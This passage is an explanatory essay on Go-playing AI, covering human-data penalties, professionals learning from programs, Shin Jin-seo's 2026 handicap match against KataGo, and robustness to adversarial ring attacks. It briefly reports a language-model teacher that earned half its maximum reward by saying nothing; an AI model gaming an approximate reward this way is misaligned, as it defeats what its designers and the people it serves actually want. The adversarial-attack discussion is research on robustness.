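In the Scientific American article, Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, doubted that AlphaGo Zero's method would carry over to language or robotics, which have no clear objective. He was too pessimistic about language, since reinforcement learning has become an important part of training language models. But it works best for them on problems whose answers a program can check, which fits his concern about unclear objectives.

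Go is unusually well suited to agents that learn from scratch. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and its losses harmed no one. A self-driving car cannot practise this way on public roads because its mistakes could injure people. Simulation removes that danger, but the simulated traffic has to behave like real traffic, so building the simulator also requires human data.

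The rules of Go also define winning exactly. When a reward only approximates what people want, behaviour unlike theirs can be a warning sign. Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to act as a teacher, and it learned to get half the maximum reward by saying nothing. A policy closer to that of real teachers would have been more useful, even though it would have received less reward.

When an agent has to work with people, human conventions are part of the task. In Diplomacy, the agents trained with a penalty for departing from human play scored about twice as much against people as DORA, which learned without human data. Staying closer to human play did not visibly lower their scores, since the version with the stronger penalty did about as well as the one with the weaker penalty.

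### People learned from the programs

Human play can also move closer to computer play. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a strong Go program to rate decades of professional moves. Professionals made better moves after superhuman programs appeared, and they tried more moves that nobody had played before. These new moves tended to be better than earlier new moves had been.

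Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, looked at how complicated professional positions are. They treated each position as a network of stone groups and contested areas. The link between two of these, $i$ and $j$, has the strength

$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L}\;\Big|\overline{\Delta_i\,\Delta_j}\Big|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between $i$ and $j$, and $L$ shrinks as the board fills up. To find $\Delta_i$, the researchers placed a stone at random and recorded how much this changed KataGo's prediction of who would own the points around $i$. They averaged the product over many stones. A large average means that ownership of the points around $i$ and $j$ depends on the same moves. The factors $E$ adjust for liberties and for the size of a contested area.

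The researchers then took the largest eigenvalue of the table of links as the position's tension. If every link has strength $w$, three separate pairs of linked groups give a tension of $w$, while three groups that all depend on one another give $2w$. Tension therefore rises when one move can affect many parts of the board at once.

Cerioli and colleagues applied it to professional games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 for each four-year period. Tension stayed fairly level until it began to rise in 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise. Modern professionals' games came close to the tension of games by the program Leela Zero, which stayed slightly higher. General improvement in skill cannot explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger, with beginners creating a lot of it by fighting at close quarters.

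AlphaGo appeared in 2016, so it cannot have started a rise that began eight years earlier. Cerioli and colleagues point out that programs such as Crazy Stone had begun to use tree search by then, but professionals probably had little to learn from those programs. A chart by Silver and Hassabis places Crazy Stone about 1,200 Elo points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui. The peak just after 2016 is better evidence of learning from AI. Even so, professionals made more errors as fights accumulated in the middle of the game, so they had taken on more complexity than they could handle as well as the engines do.

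An anchor policy based on games from before 2016 would penalise some moves that professionals now consider normal. Cerioli and colleagues also cite earlier work in which players who learned from AI converged on fewer patterns. If so, newer records may contain better but less varied moves.

### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move, an advantage worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin chose this handicap because he thought that people could not win an even game and that three stones would make him the favourite.

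| Game | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | KataGo won when Shin resigned | 245 |
| 2 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to a corner stone. Shin later estimated that this lost KataGo about one point, but it made a month of his preparation useless. For the second game he chose a long joseki from the AlphaGo era. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he played more than 50 moves of it without a mistake, which settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that his estimated chance of winning never fell below 95% in the third game.

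The result surprised many people. Some analysts had suggested that Shin might need as many as six stones, and International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice with two stones. Six now looks far too many for a player of his level, but three games cannot establish the right number. A player who won only a quarter of such games would still win a three-game series about 16% of the time, and Shin himself said he was not confident he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones.

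The margins are another rough measure of how close Shin's moves were to KataGo's in quality. Starting about 18 points behind, KataGo made up around 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third, less than a tenth of a point for each of its moves. The difference in quality may have been even smaller, because a player who is ahead often gives up a few points for safety. In the first game, KataGo gained mostly in one large fight and was ahead by 28.8 points when Shin resigned.

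Shin remarked that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks even when it is behind. In self-play, a program trains against an opponent that answers as it would, so it has little reason to try a doubtful move that only a person would answer wrongly. KataGo might have done better in these games with a model of human mistakes. Human data could therefore make a program stronger against people even if it made the program's moves objectively worse.

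The news accounts describe ordinary fights and territory, with no attack on a ring of stones, so the best human needs a head start of roughly two stones in ordinary play. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur, had given a KataGo-based program a nine-stone head start and still won by attacking a ring. That program predated KataGo's training on rings, but the two results show that a program's average strength can be a poor guide to its worst case.

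Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, told The Korea Times that even three stones would have been difficult if people hadn't spent ten years learning from AI. If he is right, an agent held to the standard of the best human play would give up less strength today than in 2016.

### Separating the costs

Human data can make an agent worse in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

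An agent loses strength when it correctly judges a move to be better than the human one, but a penalty for departing from human play keeps it from playing that move. This can happen even when the human move is good. A weaker penalty reduces the loss but also lets the agent act on more of its own misjudgements. In chess and Go, adding a little search to imitation recovered a lot of strength and predicted human moves slightly better than imitation alone, so the first gains in strength may not make an agent's play less human.

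An agent that inherits mistakes from human data can perform worse than if it had never seen the data. Cornelisse and colleagues' simulated cars left the road more often with the human penalty than without it, although they caused fewer collisions. In the earlier version of that experiment, the recorded actions were faulty because the researchers had reconstructed them from imperfect measurements. More recordings with the same fault would not have helped. The developer has to correct the records or let the agent override them based on its own experience.

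Other failures come from gaps in the records rather than from copied human mistakes. Professionals rarely face a large ring in danger, so Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned almost nothing about such positions from a million human games. Changing the size of a penalty doesn't fill this gap. An expert would have to play from those positions, or another source would have to supply the right answers.

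The cost of demonstrations depends on whether the records already exist. Chess servers provide billions of moves from people playing for fun. For Minecraft, OpenAI had to pay people to play for about 2,000 hours before it could use unlabelled video. Methods such as DAgger cost more per example, because an expert has to say what to do in whatever situations the agent gets into. In Cornelisse and colleagues' simulator, however, half an hour of recorded driving was enough for most of the benefit.

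Trying to make an agent as robust as humans can also weaken its ordinary play, even if it trains on no human games. When Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against nine rounds of adversaries, the final network was about 107 Elo points weaker at ordinary Go. Training on attacks left less practice for ordinary games and perhaps used some of the network's capacity.

### Why Go should not force a choice

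In many tasks, better resistance to attack necessarily means worse average performance. Suppose a program can identify an animal in a photograph by its texture, which is right 99% of the time, or by its outline, which is right 90% of the time. An attacker can reverse the texture clue but cannot change the outline. When the clues disagree, the program has to rely on one of them. Relying on texture gives 99% accuracy on ordinary photographs but 1% under attack, while relying on the outline gives 90% on both. More training cannot remove this conflict, because it comes from the clues themselves.

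Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental conflict of this kind in Go, because the game is already adversarial and one player's gain is the other's loss. A more exact argument follows from the rules. Both players see the whole board, nothing is random, and the usual scoring rules out draws, so with perfect play every position is a win for one side or the other. A perfect player in a winning position beats every opponent, whether a professional or an adversary, so its average and worst-case results are the same. In a losing position, it can choose the move its usual opponents are most likely to answer badly, and it risks nothing, since a perfect opponent would win anyway.

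Hidden information changes this, even in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose most opponents in rock-paper-scissors choose scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. Always choosing rock wins 50% of rounds and loses 25%, which is better than choosing at random. But an adversary who notices will choose paper every time and win every round.

In Go, saving a ring that is about to die is correct no matter who attacked it. The 107 points that Tseng and colleagues' network lost must therefore come from limits on the network or its training. KataGo's official training suggests that the loss can be small when little of the training is devoted to rings. Its networks kept getting stronger after 2022, while a few tenths of a percent of their training games started from ring positions. But they remained vulnerable to new ring attacks, and none of the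 defences that Tseng and colleagues tested made a network as robust as humans. Nobody has yet shown how much ordinary strength a Go program would have to give up in practice to become that robust.
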